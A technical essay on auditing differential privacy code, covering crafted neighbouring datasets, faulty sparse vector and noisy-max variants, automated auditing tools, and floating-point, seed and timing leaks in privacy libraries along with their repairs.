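A novice might add Laplace noise of scale ε to each bar of a histogram, when the correct scale is 1/ε. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Violations of Differential Privacy*, tested this mistake on the bar heights (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) and (2, 1, 1, 1, 1), with the event that the first bar comes out below 1. This event has probability ½ on the first dataset and ½e^(−1/ε) on the second, so a program that claims an epsilon of 0.2 has a true epsilon of 5. An event about any other bar would have the same probability on both datasets, so it would give a lower bound of zero on epsilon. The test can catch the bug only at a claimed epsilon below 1, because at 1 the two scales are equal and above 1 the faulty code adds more noise than it needs.

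When testing report-noisy-max, much can depend on the choice of neighbouring datasets. The mechanism takes a list of counts, adds Laplace noise of scale 2/ε to each, and returns the position of the largest noisy count. One person may affect every count by 1, but the mechanism still satisfies ε-differential privacy for a list of any length because it reveals only the position. A common mistake is to return the largest noisy value instead.

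Suppose the faulty version claims an epsilon of 1.5 and there are five counts. If all the true counts are 0, the largest noisy value is negative only when all five noise terms are negative, which has probability 1/32, or 0.031. If all the true counts are 1, each noisy count is e^0.75 times less likely to be negative, so the probability falls to 0.0007. The true epsilon is therefore at least 5 × 0.75 = 3.75. If the auditor had changed only one of the five counts, no event could have given a bound above 0.75, and the program would have passed.

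A longer list makes the violation larger but harder to detect. With ten counts, the same event proves an epsilon of 7.5, but its probabilities on the two datasets are about one in 1,000 and one in 1.9 million.

Exponential noise, which is never negative, is also safe when the mechanism returns only the position. A version that returns the value has no finite epsilon. The output cannot be below 1 if all the true counts are 1, but it falls below 1 about 4% of the time if they are all 0.

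### Pairs that expose common faults

For ordinary statistical programs, an auditor can choose pairs by thinking of a specific mistake and asking which person's data would reveal it.

| Suspected fault | What differs between the datasets | Output event |
|---|---|---|
| Values not clipped to the declared range | A record far outside the range | A sum too large for any valid record |
| Categories read from the data | The only record in some category | The category's name appears |
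| Contributions per person not limited | One person with many rows | A high count |
| Exact number of records used | One record of zero against two | An average far from zero |
| Empty input not handled | No records against one | An error or a special value |
| Non-finite values let through | A record that is infinite or "not a number" | An output that is infinite or "not a number" |

The two datasets must be neighbours under the relation that the claim uses. Under replace-one, the auditor would replace an ordinary record with the crafted one and could not change the number of records. The relation is not always easy to find out. On the blog *Ted is writing things*, Desfontaines recommends unifying and clearly documenting the privacy notion used by the different methods of one open-source library.

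**Extreme values.** Suppose a program sums ages, with declared bounds of 0 and 100, and adds Laplace noise of scale 100 to achieve an epsilon of 1. If the code fails to clip the ages, adding a record of 100 still gives an epsilon of exactly 1, so an audit that uses only plausible ages will miss the bug. Adding a record of 1,000 gives an epsilon of 10, and larger records raise it without limit.

**New categories.** A program that publishes a noisy count for each diagnosis in a table may take its list of diagnoses from the table itself. If so, adding the only patient with a rare disease adds a line to the output. Noise in the count doesn't hide this, because the disease's name appears with probability 1 on one dataset and 0 on the other. A distinguisher that uses only the counts would miss the difference.

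**Dataset size.** Suppose a program sums values between 0 and 1, adds Laplace noise of scale 1, and divides by the exact number of records, much like the faulty noisy-mean programs that González and colleagues tested. With a single record of 0, the output is more than 3 away from zero with probability e^(−3), or 0.050. With two records of 0, the noise has to exceed 6 in magnitude, which happens with probability e^(−6), or 0.0025. The first probability is e^3 times the second, so the program's true epsilon is at least 3, although it claims 1.

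The same fault is practically impossible to detect in a large dataset. With neighbouring datasets of 1,000 and 1,001 records, all 0, the event that proves an epsilon of 3 has a probability of at most e^(−3,000). Small datasets are usually better for auditing because one person makes up a larger share of the data.

Computing the mean of an empty dataset may cause a division by zero. If the program then stops with an error, that error counts as an output, and it distinguishes the empty dataset from one with a single record. A test harness that discards failed runs and retries would hide this violation.

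**Infinities and not-a-number values.** Standard computer arithmetic has special values for infinity and for undefined results such as zero divided by zero. The undefined value is called "not a number" (NaN), and any size comparison with it is false. A clipping step that replaces x with 100 if x is greater than 100, and with 0 if x is less than 0, therefore leaves NaN unchanged. The whole sum then becomes NaN, and adding noise doesn't change that. The same clipping step would replace infinity with 100, so infinity causes a problem only if the step is missing. Other pairs of datasets exploit the rounding of ordinary numbers, but designing them requires understanding how the noise generator works.

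### A faulty sparse vector algorithm, worked in full

Some mistakes lie in the logic of the algorithm, and no single odd record reveals them. The sparse vector technique is the best-known example. It answers a long series of queries with only "above" or "below" a threshold, and its attraction is that the "below" answers cost almost nothing. Lyu, Su and Li (2016), in *Understanding the Sparse Vector Technique for Differential Privacy*, prove a correct version private and explain why four published versions fall short of their claims. For queries of sensitivity 1, the correct version works as follows:

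1. Add Laplace noise of scale 2/ε to the threshold, once.
2. For each query, add fresh Laplace noise of scale 4c/ε to the true answer, and report "above" if the result reaches the noisy threshold and "below" otherwise.
3. Stop after c reports of "above".

The proof compares a run on one dataset with a run on its neighbour in which the threshold noise is higher by 1. This shift offsets any change in the true answers, so every "below" is at least as likely as before. It changes the probability density of the threshold noise by a factor of at most e^(ε/2), and this factor applies only once, however many queries there are. The "above" reports become less likely, and the noise on the queries must be large enough to limit that drop. That noise therefore grows with c, the maximum number of "above" reports, and the algorithm must stop when it reaches c.

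One faulty version, published in 2015, leaves out both precautions. Its query noise has scale 2/ε regardless of the number of "above" reports, and it never stops.

To break it, the test uses 2m queries and a threshold of 0. On dataset D, every true answer is 0. On the neighbouring dataset D′, the first m answers are 1 and the last m are −1. The output event is m reports of "below" followed by m of "above". On D′, the first half of this output is less likely because the answers are higher, and the second half is less likely because they are lower. Raising the threshold would make the first half more likely but the second half less likely, so the shift in the proof no longer works.

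Let z be the threshold noise, p(z) its density, and F the cumulative distribution function of the query noise. Once z is fixed, the reports are independent, so

Pr[event on D] = ∫ p(z) [F(z)(1 − F(z))]^m dz,

Pr[event on D′] = ∫ p(z) [F(z − 1)(1 − F(z + 1))]^m dz.

For every z, the first square bracket is at least e^(ε/2) times the second. The ratio of the two probabilities is therefore at least e^(mε/2). This bound grows without limit as m increases, so no finite epsilon holds for this algorithm.

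The integrals also have exact solutions. The first equals (m!)²/(2m + 1)!. Calling this value A, the second equals e^(−mε) [e^(−ε/2) A + (1 − e^(−ε/2)) 4^(−m)]. For a claimed epsilon of 1, they give:

| Queries (2m) | Probability on D | Probability on D′ | Epsilon proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.167 | 0.073 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.033 | 0.0061 | 1.70 |
| 10 | 0.00036 | 0.0000041 | 4.49 |
| 20 | 0.00000026 | 0.000000000024 | 9.28 |

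Two queries are not enough to refute the claim, but four are. By a rough normal approximation, the excess reaches two standard errors after about 1,100 runs per dataset with four queries, about 13,000 with ten, and about 16 million with twenty. An auditor who only wants to refute the claim should therefore use a short list of queries, even though a long one has a far larger violation.

Other variants fail on different pairs. A 2014 version adds no noise to the queries. With true answers (0, 1) on D and (1, 0) on D′, the output "below, above" occurs on D whenever the threshold noise lies between 0 and 1, which has probability 0.20 at a claimed epsilon of 1. The same output is impossible on D′, because the noisy threshold would have to be above 1 and also no higher than 0. Two queries are therefore enough to show that this version satisfies no finite epsilon.

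A version from 2011 lecture notes stops correctly but publishes the noisy answer itself instead of "above". Lyu and colleagues compare m answers of 0 followed by a 1 with m answers of 1 followed by a 0. The output is m reports of "below" and then the number 0. That number reveals that the noisy threshold was at most 0, so the privacy proof can't rely on shifting the threshold freely, and the probability ratio grows as e^((m−1)ε/2). An auditor would replace the exact number with a small interval around it, because a continuous output almost never equals any exact value.

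Another 2014 version keeps the stopping rule but does not increase the query noise with c. Its epsilon is finite, but it is (1 + 6c)/4 times the claimed one, or (1 + 3c)/4 times if all answers move in the same direction. This version was designed to find frequent combinations of items, where c runs from 50 to 400, so the epsilon it guarantees is about 38 to 300 times the claimed one.

Counterexamples need checking as carefully as proofs do. *On the Privacy Properties of Variants on the Sparse Vector Technique* (2015) had already argued that some of these versions satisfy no finite epsilon. The conclusion was correct, but Lyu and colleagues found an error in the argument. The argument restricts the threshold noise to an interval on which each extra pair of queries multiplies the ratio by at least some κ above 1, and concludes that the ratio grows without limit. But the interval has to widen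 as the number of queries grows, and κ then falls towards 1. The same reasoning would imply that the correct algorithm isn't private either. An audit that runs the code is a useful check on such arguments.

### Searching through a list of candidates

Finding these pairs by hand takes an expert who already suspects the fault. Ding and colleagues built StatDP to find them automatically for claims with δ = 0. The user supplies the code, the claimed epsilon, and a description of how much the query answers can differ between neighbours.

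StatDP builds each candidate pair as two lists of five or ten answers that differ in one of seven patterns. For example, one answer may rise while the others stay the same, one may rise while the rest fall, all may rise, or half may rise and half fall. The lists are short so that a programmer can trace a counterexample through the code by hand. If an algorithm also needs settings such as a threshold, StatDP analyses the source code to look for values that keep the noise small and make the program take different branches on the two inputs. If the answers were 1 on one dataset and 2 on the other, it would place the threshold between them.

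For each candidate pair, the tool runs the program 100,000 times on each input and tries many events. If the output is a list of numbers, it checks whether a single entry, the average, the minimum or the maximum falls in a given interval. If the output is a list of categories, it counts how often each category appears and how many entries differ from a run without noise. It also checks the length of the output when that can vary, which would catch a program that reads its list of categories from the data.

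StatDP selects the most suspicious combination and tests it on 500,000 fresh runs per input, which avoids the selection bias that Dorseuil and colleagues later found in other audits. If the event occurs c₁ times on one input and c₂ times on the other, the tool keeps each of the c₁ occurrences with probability e^(−ε). When the event is exactly e^ε times as likely on the first input, the reduced count has the same distribution as c₂. StatDP then uses Fisher's exact test, a standard test for comparing two proportions, to check whether the reduced count is too large. Because the reduction is random, StatDP repeats it and averages the p-values. An average of valid p-values can be too small by up to a factor of two, so a cautious auditor would double it.

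StatDP produced counterexamples for all the faulty algorithms in the study: two versions of noisy max, the histogram with the wrong scale, and four variants of sparse vector. One of the sparse vector variants has a finite true epsilon. With c = 1, it is 0.35, 1.225 and 2.625 for claimed epsilons of 0.2, 0.7 and 1.5. StatDP found evidence of a violation when testing epsilons up to about 0.3, 1.1 and 2.3, respectively. Each test of one epsilon took less than 23 seconds on a machine with 32 logical cores.

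However, StatDP's event search can miss violations that appear only in rare outputs. Ding and colleagues describe a program that outputs 1 with probability e^(−9) on one input and always outputs 0 otherwise. The program satisfies no finite epsilon. They say that showing this would take billions of runs, but that many are needed only to rule out very large epsilons. Half a million runs per input would produce about 62 ones on the first input and none on the other, which is enough for a lower bound of about 2.5. StatDP would still miss the violation because its search skips any event that occurs fewer than 100e^ε times in 100,000 runs, and this one would occur about 12 times.

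### Searching by gradient

A fixed list of patterns cannot contain every revealing pair. *DP-Finder* (Bichsel, Gehr and colleagues, 2018) instead uses optimisation to search for the two neighbouring inputs and the output event that maximise the logarithm of the ratio of the event's probabilities. This ratio is hard to optimise when it is estimated from repeated runs, because the estimate changes in jumps. A small change in an input either changes whether a run's output counts as the event or has no effect, so an optimiser has no slope to follow.

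DP-Finder begins with a random pair and event. It draws the noise for many runs in advance, so that each run is no longer random, and replaces each sharp condition with a smooth one. A comparison such as "x is at least T" becomes an S-shaped curve that rises steeply from 0 to 1 near T, and "A and B" becomes the product of their values. This makes the estimate a smooth function of the inputs, so a standard optimiser can improve the inputs while keeping them neighbours. DP-Finder also requires the event to have a probability of at least 1%, so that the result is measurable.

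DP-Finder uses the same noise draws for both inputs, so most runs give the same result on both and chance affects the ratio much less. Without shared noise, estimating epsilon to within 0.002 for an event with a probability of 10% would take almost 100 million runs per input. DP-Finder starts with 2,000 runs and doubles the number until its estimated error is below 0.002. The confidence intervals in the search are heuristic, so the tool passes the best candidate to a program that calculates the probabilities exactly. The exact calculation succeeded for every algorithm in the study.

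Bichsel and colleagues ran 50 searches on each of nine algorithms. For noisy max with a proved epsilon of 0.1, the best pair of neighbouring datasets gave a lower bound of 0.099, so the proved bound is nearly tight. Their tool also found an infinite violation in the sparse vector variant without query noise. The median violation was 2 to 33 times as large as with random pairs, depending on the algorithm.

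The variant worked through above is a harder case. For four queries and a claimed epsilon of 0.1, DP-Finder proved a lower bound of 0.173 on the true epsilon, slightly higher than the 0.158 from the published hand-made pair. Both bounds refute the claim, but the best known upper bound is 0.45, and the search does not show whether a worse pair exists or the upper bound is too high.

The method needs the source code and loops of known length. In its published form, it also needs noise that does not depend on the input. Bichsel and colleagues say it does not scale to complex real-world algorithms.

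### Learning the event from the outputs

For a given pair of datasets and a fixed false positive rate, the best event to test is the one with the highest true positive rate. It consists of the outputs with the largest likelihood ratios, meaning those most probable on the first dataset relative to the second. An auditor who doesn't know the two distributions can train a classifier on outputs from both. With equal numbers of each, a perfect classifier gives an output with likelihood ratio r a probability of r/(1 + r) of coming from the first dataset, so sorting outputs by this score is the same as sorting them by r.

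*DP-Sniper* (Bichsel, Steffen and colleagues, 2021) trains a classifier on the program's outputs and uses the set of outputs that score above a threshold as the event to test. A companion procedure, DD-Search, applies this method to candidate pairs of neighbouring datasets. The approach is black-box, and users need to supply only one function that runs their mechanism. Unlike StatDP, it does not require a suitable event to be listed in advance, but the classifier must be flexible enough to learn the difference between the outputs on the two datasets.

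In *Eureka*, Lu, Magdon-Ismail and colleagues prove a general link between estimating privacy parameters and finding the best possible classifier. The largest violation of an (ε, δ) claim occurs on the set of outputs whose likelihood ratio exceeds e^ε. At ε = 1, a perfect classifier would assign these outputs a probability above 0.731. An imperfect classifier weakens the bound but does not cause a false alarm, provided the auditor measures the error rates on fresh runs.

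Density estimation is a more direct alternative. The auditor estimates the probability density of the output on each dataset, for instance by smoothing a histogram of the runs, and looks for the point where the ratio of the two densities is largest. This works well when the output is a single number, although the estimated ratio is least reliable where both densities are small, which is often where the violation is. The number of runs needed also grows rapidly with the number of values in the output, since dividing each of ten values into ten intervals produces ten billion cells. A classifier only has to learn which outputs are more likely under one dataset than the other, so it can work with far fewer runs when the two distributions differ in a simple way.

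Another approach replaces the event with a smooth score. If f assigns each output a number between 0 and 1, then an (ε, δ) guarantee implies

average of f on D − e^ε × average of f on D′ ≤ δ.

An event is the special case in which f takes only the values 0 and 1. The largest possible value of the left-hand side is a divergence, a measure of how different two distributions are. The auditor can search for the f that brings the left-hand side closest to this maximum. Google Research's *DP-Auditorium* is a Python library with tests of this kind. It separates the search for datasets from the test, so users can combine any "dataset finder" with any "tester".

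Google Research lists the variety of privacy guarantees among the difficulties it wanted to address. Rényi differential privacy, for example, limits an average of powers of the likelihood ratio instead of the ratio for each event. A test based on the matching divergence checks that limit directly, but a test that counts how often one event occurs does not.

### Choosing epsilon and delta together

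When delta is positive, the auditor also has to choose which pair of epsilon and delta to test. The obvious choice is the claimed pair, and earlier tools fixed one of the two numbers and searched for a violation in the other. *Group and Attack* (2023), which introduces the tool Delta-Siege, points out that many pairs lead to the same program. With Gaussian noise, the code converts epsilon and delta into a single standard deviation. The program has to satisfy every pair that gives the same standard deviation, so a violation of any one of them reveals a fault.

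In the earlier count with Gaussian noise, a standard deviation of 1 gives an epsilon of 4.38 at a delta of 0.00001. If a bug reduces the noise by 20%, testing the original claim would take roughly a million runs per dataset. A standard deviation of 1 also gives an epsilon of 1 at a delta of 0.127. The faulty program's delta at that epsilon is 0.221, and a few hundred runs are enough to detect the difference.

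Delta-Siege can work on top of the other search methods. It found violations, several of them previously unknown, in most of the frameworks tested, and it outperformed existing tools in 84% of cases. Its results can also help a programmer find the cause of a violation.

### Auditing noise that users add themselves

In local differential privacy, each user adds noise on their own device before sending anything, so the organisation collecting the data never sees the true values. The survey with coin flips is an example. The guarantee applies to any two values a user might hold, so the auditor can choose two values instead of crafting two datasets, which is simpler. The auditor runs the user's side of the program many times with each value, counts how often an event occurs, and applies the same inequality and confidence intervals.

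*Revealing the True Cost of Locally Differentially Private Protocols* (Arcolezi and Gambs, 2024) audited eight protocols for estimating how common each value is in a population. The distinguisher guesses a user's true value from their report. At a theoretical epsilon of 2, the audit's estimate was close to 2 for generalised randomised response, which sends either the true value or a random other one. The estimate was as low as half the theoretical value for some of the other seven protocols, and as low as a quarter for binary local hashing. Arcolezi and Gambs suggest that either the attacks are too weak or the theoretical bounds are too high.

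For at least two of these protocols, a short calculation shows that the attack is too weak. In symmetric unary encoding, the user writes their value as a row of bits with a single 1, then flips each bit with probability 0.27 (at an epsilon of 2). The attack picks at random among the positions that show a 1, which discards information. For comparing values v₁ and v₂, a better event to test is a 1 in the bit for v₁ and a 0 in the bit for v₂. This event has probability 0.534 if the user holds v₁ and 0.072 if they hold v₂. The ratio is e², so the epsilon of 2 is exact.

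In binary local hashing, the user picks a random function that maps every value to one of two labels, and sends the function with a noisy version of their label. The better event here is that the reported label matches v₁'s label but not v₂'s. Its probability is about 0.440 when the user's value is v₁ and 0.060 when it is v₂, again a ratio of e². The lower estimates describe how well an attacker could do if they had to name the user's value, which is what Arcolezi and Gambs set out to measure. They would be poor evidence that a protocol leaks less than its claimed epsilon allows.

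*KV-Auditor* (Xu, Wang and Meng, 2025) extends this to pairs of a key and a number, such as an app and the time someone spends on it. The auditor simulates two equally large groups of users rather than trying to guess the exact number, which can take infinitely many values. Everyone in a group holds the same crafted pair, and the two groups' numbers are at opposite ends of the permitted range. The auditor then compares how often each possible report occurs in the two groups and takes the largest resulting bound on epsilon.

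Xu and colleagues consider only reports that occur in both groups. This avoids dividing by zero, but it excludes the strongest evidence of a fault, a report that only one of the two inputs can produce. Using an upper confidence limit on the zero count would also avoid dividing by zero, and would keep those reports. Xu and colleagues also note that at large epsilons some reports are so rare that the audit underestimates the privacy loss.

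### High-dimensional outputs and rare events

Real programs often publish many numbers, and the event that proves their full epsilon may require every number to fall in a particular range. Suppose one person adds 1 to each of twenty counts, and a program publishes all of them with Laplace noise at an epsilon of 0.1 each, for a total epsilon of 2. To prove that total, the auditor could test whether all twenty outputs are at least as large as the true counts with the person included. This event has a probability of about one in a million when the person is present and one in 7.7 million when they are absent, so the auditor would probably never see it in half a million runs. Even the best event with a false positive rate of 1% would prove an epsilon of only about 1.1.

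A classifier does not remove this limit, since it can only find the best event among those that occur often enough to measure. A post on testing privacy code from the blog *Ted is writing things* gives the same warning about complex pipelines and mentions earlier work showing that black-box verification is computationally intractable.

Some faults are harder to find because they appear only in datasets with many records, where each run takes longer and there are more possible pairs to test. A programmer could also hide a fault deliberately, for instance by making the program leak only when one particular record is present. Ding and colleagues say that StatDP is not meant for that situation. A grey-box auditor has an easier task with the twenty counts, because confirming an epsilon of 0.1 for one count requires only an event with a probability of about one half.

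## Violations caused by floating-point arithmetic, random numbers and timing

A program can implement a correctly proven algorithm and still exceed its claimed epsilon. The proof assumes exact real numbers, unpredictable noise, and an observer who sees only the published value. But computers round their numbers, generate "random" numbers by a fixed rule, and take a measurable time to answer.

### How rounding raises the sensitivity of a sum

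Most programs store fractional numbers in floating-point format, a binary form of scientific notation. A 32-bit number has 24 significant binary digits and a 64-bit number has 53. Because the number of digits is fixed, the gaps between representable numbers widen as the numbers grow. In the 32-bit format, neighbouring numbers are 1 apart just below 2^24 (16,777,216) and 2 apart just above it. The computer rounds the result of every addition to the nearest representable number.

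Suppose a program sums values between 0 and 4096 in 32-bit arithmetic, in the order they are stored. Dataset D holds 4,095 records of 4096 followed by 4,096 records of 1.4. Its neighbour D′ has one more record of 4096 at the front.

| | D | D′ |
|---|---|---|
| Sum after the large records | 2^24 − 4096 | 2^24 |
| Gap between representable numbers from there on | 1 | 2 |
| What each 1.4 adds after rounding | 1 | 2 |
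| Final sum | 2^24 | 2^24 + 8192 |

The exact sums differ by 4096, which is the declared sensitivity, but the computed sums differ by 8192. Laplace noise calibrated to 4096 therefore gives a true epsilon of at least twice the claim. At a claimed epsilon of 1, a threshold at 2^24 + 8192 has the same error rates as the threshold of 2 in the hospital example, so an ordinary audit would detect the violation, but only if the auditor had found this pair first. If the small records came before the large ones, the computed sums would differ by exactly 4096 and the audit would miss the violation.

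Casacuberta, Shoemate and colleagues (2022), in *Widespread Underestimation of Sensitivity in Differentially Private Libraries*, found this type of fault while writing proofs for OpenDP, an open-source library. Every library they studied scaled its noise to the sensitivity calculated for exact arithmetic. They describe attacks that work on Google's library, IBM's diffprivlib, Chorus, OpenDP, the related SmartNoise, and PINQ, an early private query system. A larger version of the example above, with about 126 million records, raises the sensitivity of a 32-bit sum by a factor of 32,768. With 64-bit numbers, a similar attack needs about a billion records to reach a factor of 33.

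Under the replace-one relation, rounding can make a sum of just 33 records change by more than its declared sensitivity, even in 64-bit arithmetic. The declared sensitivity is the width of the permitted range, which an analyst can make extremely narrow. Casacuberta and colleagues set both bounds just above 1 and only 2^(−52) apart. The sum of 33 such values is about 33, where neighbouring 64-bit numbers are 2^(−47) apart, or 32 times the width of the range. If all 33 records are at the lower bound, the exact sum lies halfway between two representable numbers and the computer rounds it down. If one record moves to the upper bound, the computer rounds the sum up, so the computed sum changes by 32 times the declared sensitivity.

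The attack works even on ordinary-looking data. Against diffprivlib, it used a column of zeros and ones, such as whether each person had had COVID-19. The library's own clipping step turned each 0 into the lower bound and each 1 into the upper bound. At a claimed epsilon of 0.5, the distinguisher made 3 mistakes in 20,000 runs. Clopper-Pearson bounds then give a lower bound on epsilon of about 7.5, close to 7.9, the highest lower bound obtainable from 10,000 runs per dataset.

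Integer overflow can also cause violations. When a 32-bit sum passes 2,147,483,647, it usually wraps around to −2,147,483,648, so one person's data can move the total from one end of the range to the other. Diffprivlib wrapped the sum first and then added noise that did not wrap. With about 128 records, Casacuberta and colleagues told two neighbouring datasets apart in diffprivlib without a mistake in 20,000 runs. Several other libraries were not vulnerable to this attack because their noise wraps around too. Their output is the same as if they had added the noise to the exact sum and then wrapped the result, which is post-processing.

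The order of the records can also cause a violation. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding about 17 million ones and then about 8 million twos gives the right total, but in the reverse order, rounding discards all the ones. An attack using this difference correctly distinguished two neighbouring datasets in all 200 runs on SmartNoise. The evidence from a similar attack on Google's library is weaker because the sums took so long that the experiment had only 20 runs, with one mistake. A correct program would produce such a result less than 1.5% of the time. These attacks rely on treating datasets as unordered collections, so anyone claiming an epsilon should specify whether two datasets with the same records in a different order count as the same.

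Most of these pairs of datasets would never occur naturally. The risk is greatest for systems that let outsiders write their own queries, because a query can replace each row with a chosen number, turning an ordinary table into one of the crafted datasets. The practical risk is smaller for a single published table, although the proof of the claimed epsilon no longer holds.

A program that sums integers can check in advance that the number of records times the largest permitted value cannot overflow, or it can let both the sum and the noise wrap around. For fractional values, Casacuberta and colleagues prefer to convert each value to a whole number of small units, add the values and the noise as integers, and then convert back. A program that must keep floating-point sums can include the worst possible rounding error in its sensitivity. In 64-bit arithmetic, this raises the sensitivity to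 at most 1.5 times the largest permitted value for datasets of fewer than 67 million records. If the number of records is private, the program must also cap it and shuffle the records. Kahan summation, a method that keeps track of lost digits, does not stop the 33-record attack, because the computer still rounds the final total.

### What the last digits of the noise reveal

Even if the sum is correct, the noise added to it may reveal it. Mironov (2012), in *On Significance of the Least Significant Bits For Differential Privacy*, examined the usual method of generating Laplace noise, which is to draw a random number between 0 and 1, multiply its logarithm by the noise scale, and choose a sign at random. The generators in Python and Java produce only multiples of 2^(−53). The computed logarithm then maps some neighbouring inputs to the same result and skips other representable numbers. The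 noise therefore has gaps, and where they fall in the output depends on the true value.

Mironov gives an example with true counts of 0 and 1 and a claimed epsilon of 1/3. The output 1.5 + 2 × 2^(−52) can occur only if the count is 1, and the next representable number, 1.5 + 3 × 2^(−52), can occur only if the count is 0. Either output identifies the dataset with certainty, so no finite epsilon holds at δ = 0. Similarly, if the noise were always an even number, anyone could tell a count of 0 from a count of 1 by checking whether the output was odd, however large the noise. The four general-purpose systems available in 2012 (PINQ, Airavat, Fuzz and GUPT) were all vulnerable.

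Several libraries responded by improving the noise generator. Diffprivlib made its noise harder to reverse-engineer, while OpenDP and SmartNoise Core generated noise without gaps. *Precision-based attacks and interval refining* (Haney, Desfontaines and colleagues, 2022) showed that this was not enough, because adding the noise to the true count can also reveal information. When a 64-bit program adds any number to 1, the result is always a multiple of 2^(−53). When it adds noise to 0, the result is the noise itself, which may not be a multiple of 2^(−53) if it is smaller than 0.5. An output that is not such a multiple therefore rules out a true count of 1. In all three libraries, at a claimed epsilon of 1, about 25% of the outputs from a true count of 0 ruled out a true count of 1 in this way.

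Floating-point outputs can also reveal the data in programs that don't add noise directly to a value. One method for private quantiles divides the range at the data points, chooses an interval at random with probabilities set to protect privacy, and returns a uniformly random number from it. In SmartNoise Core, the records (−1, 1, 1) leave only the interval from −1 to 1, and every output is a multiple of 2^(−53). With (−1, 0, 1), the program may choose the interval from 0 to 1 and return a number that isn't a multiple of 2^(−53). SmartNoise Core required users to enable its floating-point noise, but not this quantile method.

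Gaussian noise is harder to attack because its generators are more complicated. In *Are We There Yet?*, Jin, McMurtry and colleagues (2021) attacked the generators in NumPy, PyTorch and Go. Go's generator usually multiplies a random integer by an entry from a public table of 128 numbers. The attacker subtracts each candidate count from the output, divides the difference by the noise scale and by each table entry, and checks whether any result is an integer. If this works for only one of the two counts, the attacker guesses that count. The attack could make a guess in at least 76% of trials, and at least 99% of the guesses were right.

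Jin and colleagues also attacked Opacus, Facebook's library for training models with DP-SGD. Their attacker saw the noisy gradient from one batch of handwritten digits and had to identify which of two batches had produced it. The attack succeeded in up to 92.56% of cases when the canary was a zero in a batch containing only one other digit, but did no better than guessing when the canary resembled the rest of the batch. The success rate rose as the noise increased, whereas an attack based on the size of the gradient would have become weaker. This is good evidence that the leak came from the floating-point digits of the noisy gradient.

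### Why ordinary audits miss these traces

An audit that compares outputs with a threshold would pass all these noise generators, because the overall distribution of their noise is almost exactly right. For a count at a claimed epsilon of 1, an auditor could not prove an epsilon noticeably above 1 with any threshold, however many runs they made.

The result changes if the distinguisher tests whether the output is a multiple of 2^(−53). By Haney and colleagues' figure, 100 runs per dataset would yield about 25 outputs that are not multiples from a count of 0 and none from a count of 1. This gives a lower bound on epsilon of about 1.5, which already refutes the claim, and 1,000 runs give about 4.1. The auditor must save every output exactly as the program produced it, because rounding to six decimal places, converting to 32 bits or sorting the outputs into a histogram would destroy the evidence.

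Source-code checks can miss the same errors. Annamalai and colleagues point out that programming languages designed to guarantee privacy usually rely on their basic noise components being correct. The grey-box method of Cebere and colleagues also relies on this, though it includes an optional statistical test of each component. The method would be better at finding faulty sums, such as the one in the 32-bit example.

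### Repairs and their weaknesses

Mironov's remedy, the snapping mechanism, limits the output to a fixed range and rounds it to a grid coarse enough to hide the gaps. The rounding reduces accuracy somewhat and slightly raises epsilon. *Preserving differential privacy under finite-precision semantics* (2013) notes that the method also assumes a logarithm that is correct to the last digit. Diffprivlib includes a version that requires the user to supply the output range, and its documentation recommends installing a separate mathematics package for the most faithful results.

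Another approach is to add only whole-number noise. Canonne, Kamath and Steinke proposed a Gaussian-like version in *The Discrete Gaussian for Differential Privacy*. A computer can represent this noise exactly, and adding it to a count of either 0 or 1 can produce any integer. For other data, the program must first round values to a grid. When Jin and colleagues did this in DP-SGD with a grid spacing of 0.001, the models were as accurate as those trained with ordinary Gaussian noise. However, some generators of discrete noise leak information through their running time.

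Google's library draws discrete noise and rounds to a grid chosen in advance. Haney and colleagues object that the method does not extend easily to other mechanisms, works only for part of the floating-point range, and adds a small delta to privacy guarantees that should have none.

Their alternative, interval refining, produces the same output as adding perfect noise to the true answer and then rounding once:

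1. Start with the interval from 0 to 1.
2. Pick one half of the current interval at random.
3. Convert both ends of that half into possible noisy answers, using the Laplace distribution centred on the true answer.
4. If both ends round to the same 64-bit number, publish it. Otherwise return to step 2.

Rounding a perfect result is post-processing, so the original proof still applies. The implementation made 30,000 draws per second, and 98% of them finished in a single round because each round chose among 2^63 subintervals instead of two. The method isn't a drop-in replacement everywhere, because the proofs of some algorithms, including the sparse vector technique, depend on properties of the exact noise distribution that rounding may not preserve. A library also needs to fix any errors in how it computes sums, since no noise generator can correct them.

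### Predictable random numbers

Mironov also notes that many standard random-number generators are unsuitable for security because they are predictable or start from too little randomness. Anyone who can work out the noise can subtract it and recover the exact answer. If a program starts its generator from a 32-bit seed, only about 4.3 billion noise sequences are possible. An observer who knows the true value of one of the published counts can try every seed, keep the one that reproduces the noisy version of that count, and remove the noise from all the others.

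A predictable random number generator breaks the privacy claim, because the probabilities in the definition assume randomness that the observer does not know. A statistical audit would normally still pass the program, since the noise can have exactly the right distribution. Any generator that expands a short seed produces only a limited set of sequences, but with a cryptographic generator the observer cannot feasibly find the right one.

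A seed that never changes is easier to catch, but only if the auditor restarts the program before every run. Diffprivlib has a setting that makes the noise repeatable, which is useful for testing but breaks the privacy guarantee if a developer leaves it on. With restarts, each dataset always gives the same output, so the distinguisher is always right. Without them, the noise varies from run to run and the audit misses the fault.

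### Running time

*Differential Privacy Under Fire* (Haeberlen, Pierce and Narayan, 2011) describes attacks on systems that accept queries from untrusted analysts, such as PINQ and Airavat. These systems were designed on the assumption that an analyst sees only the answer. One malicious query returns zero for every row but pauses for a second if a particular person's record contains something embarrassing, so the analyst can learn this from the delay even though the noisy answer reveals nothing.

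A time limit on each row does not solve the problem, because the query can instead finish unusually quickly when it finds the record. Haeberlen and colleagues built Fuzz, which gives every row the same amount of time and substitutes a default value if the computation overruns. This makes queries slower. According to Jin and colleagues, later researchers found a leak in Fuzz too, caused by some processors multiplying by zero faster than by other numbers.

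The noise generator's running time can leak information even when the query's running time reveals nothing. One way to draw discrete Laplace noise is to simulate coin flips and count the failures before the first success, so larger noise takes longer. Google's generator used a binary search instead, but Jin and colleagues found that running time grew linearly with the size of the noise in both implementations. Someone who can time the generator can therefore estimate the size of the noise and narrow down the true answer.

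The attacks' success rates are less convincing than that relationship. At a noise scale of 1, the timing attack on the coin-flip generator guessed the exact size of the noise 42% of the time, which Jin and colleagues compare with 10% for a random choice among ten sizes. But always guessing zero, the most common size, would be right about 46% of the time. In a test on a private sum, the attack identified the right dataset 69.15% of the time at an epsilon of 1, and its best rate for epsilons up to 10 was 99.65%. Choosing the dataset whose true sum is closer to the output, without using the running time, would succeed 69.7% of the time at an epsilon of 1 and 99.7% at an epsilon of 10. An audit of running time should therefore treat the answer and the time together as the output, and compare the resulting lower bound with the claimed epsilon.

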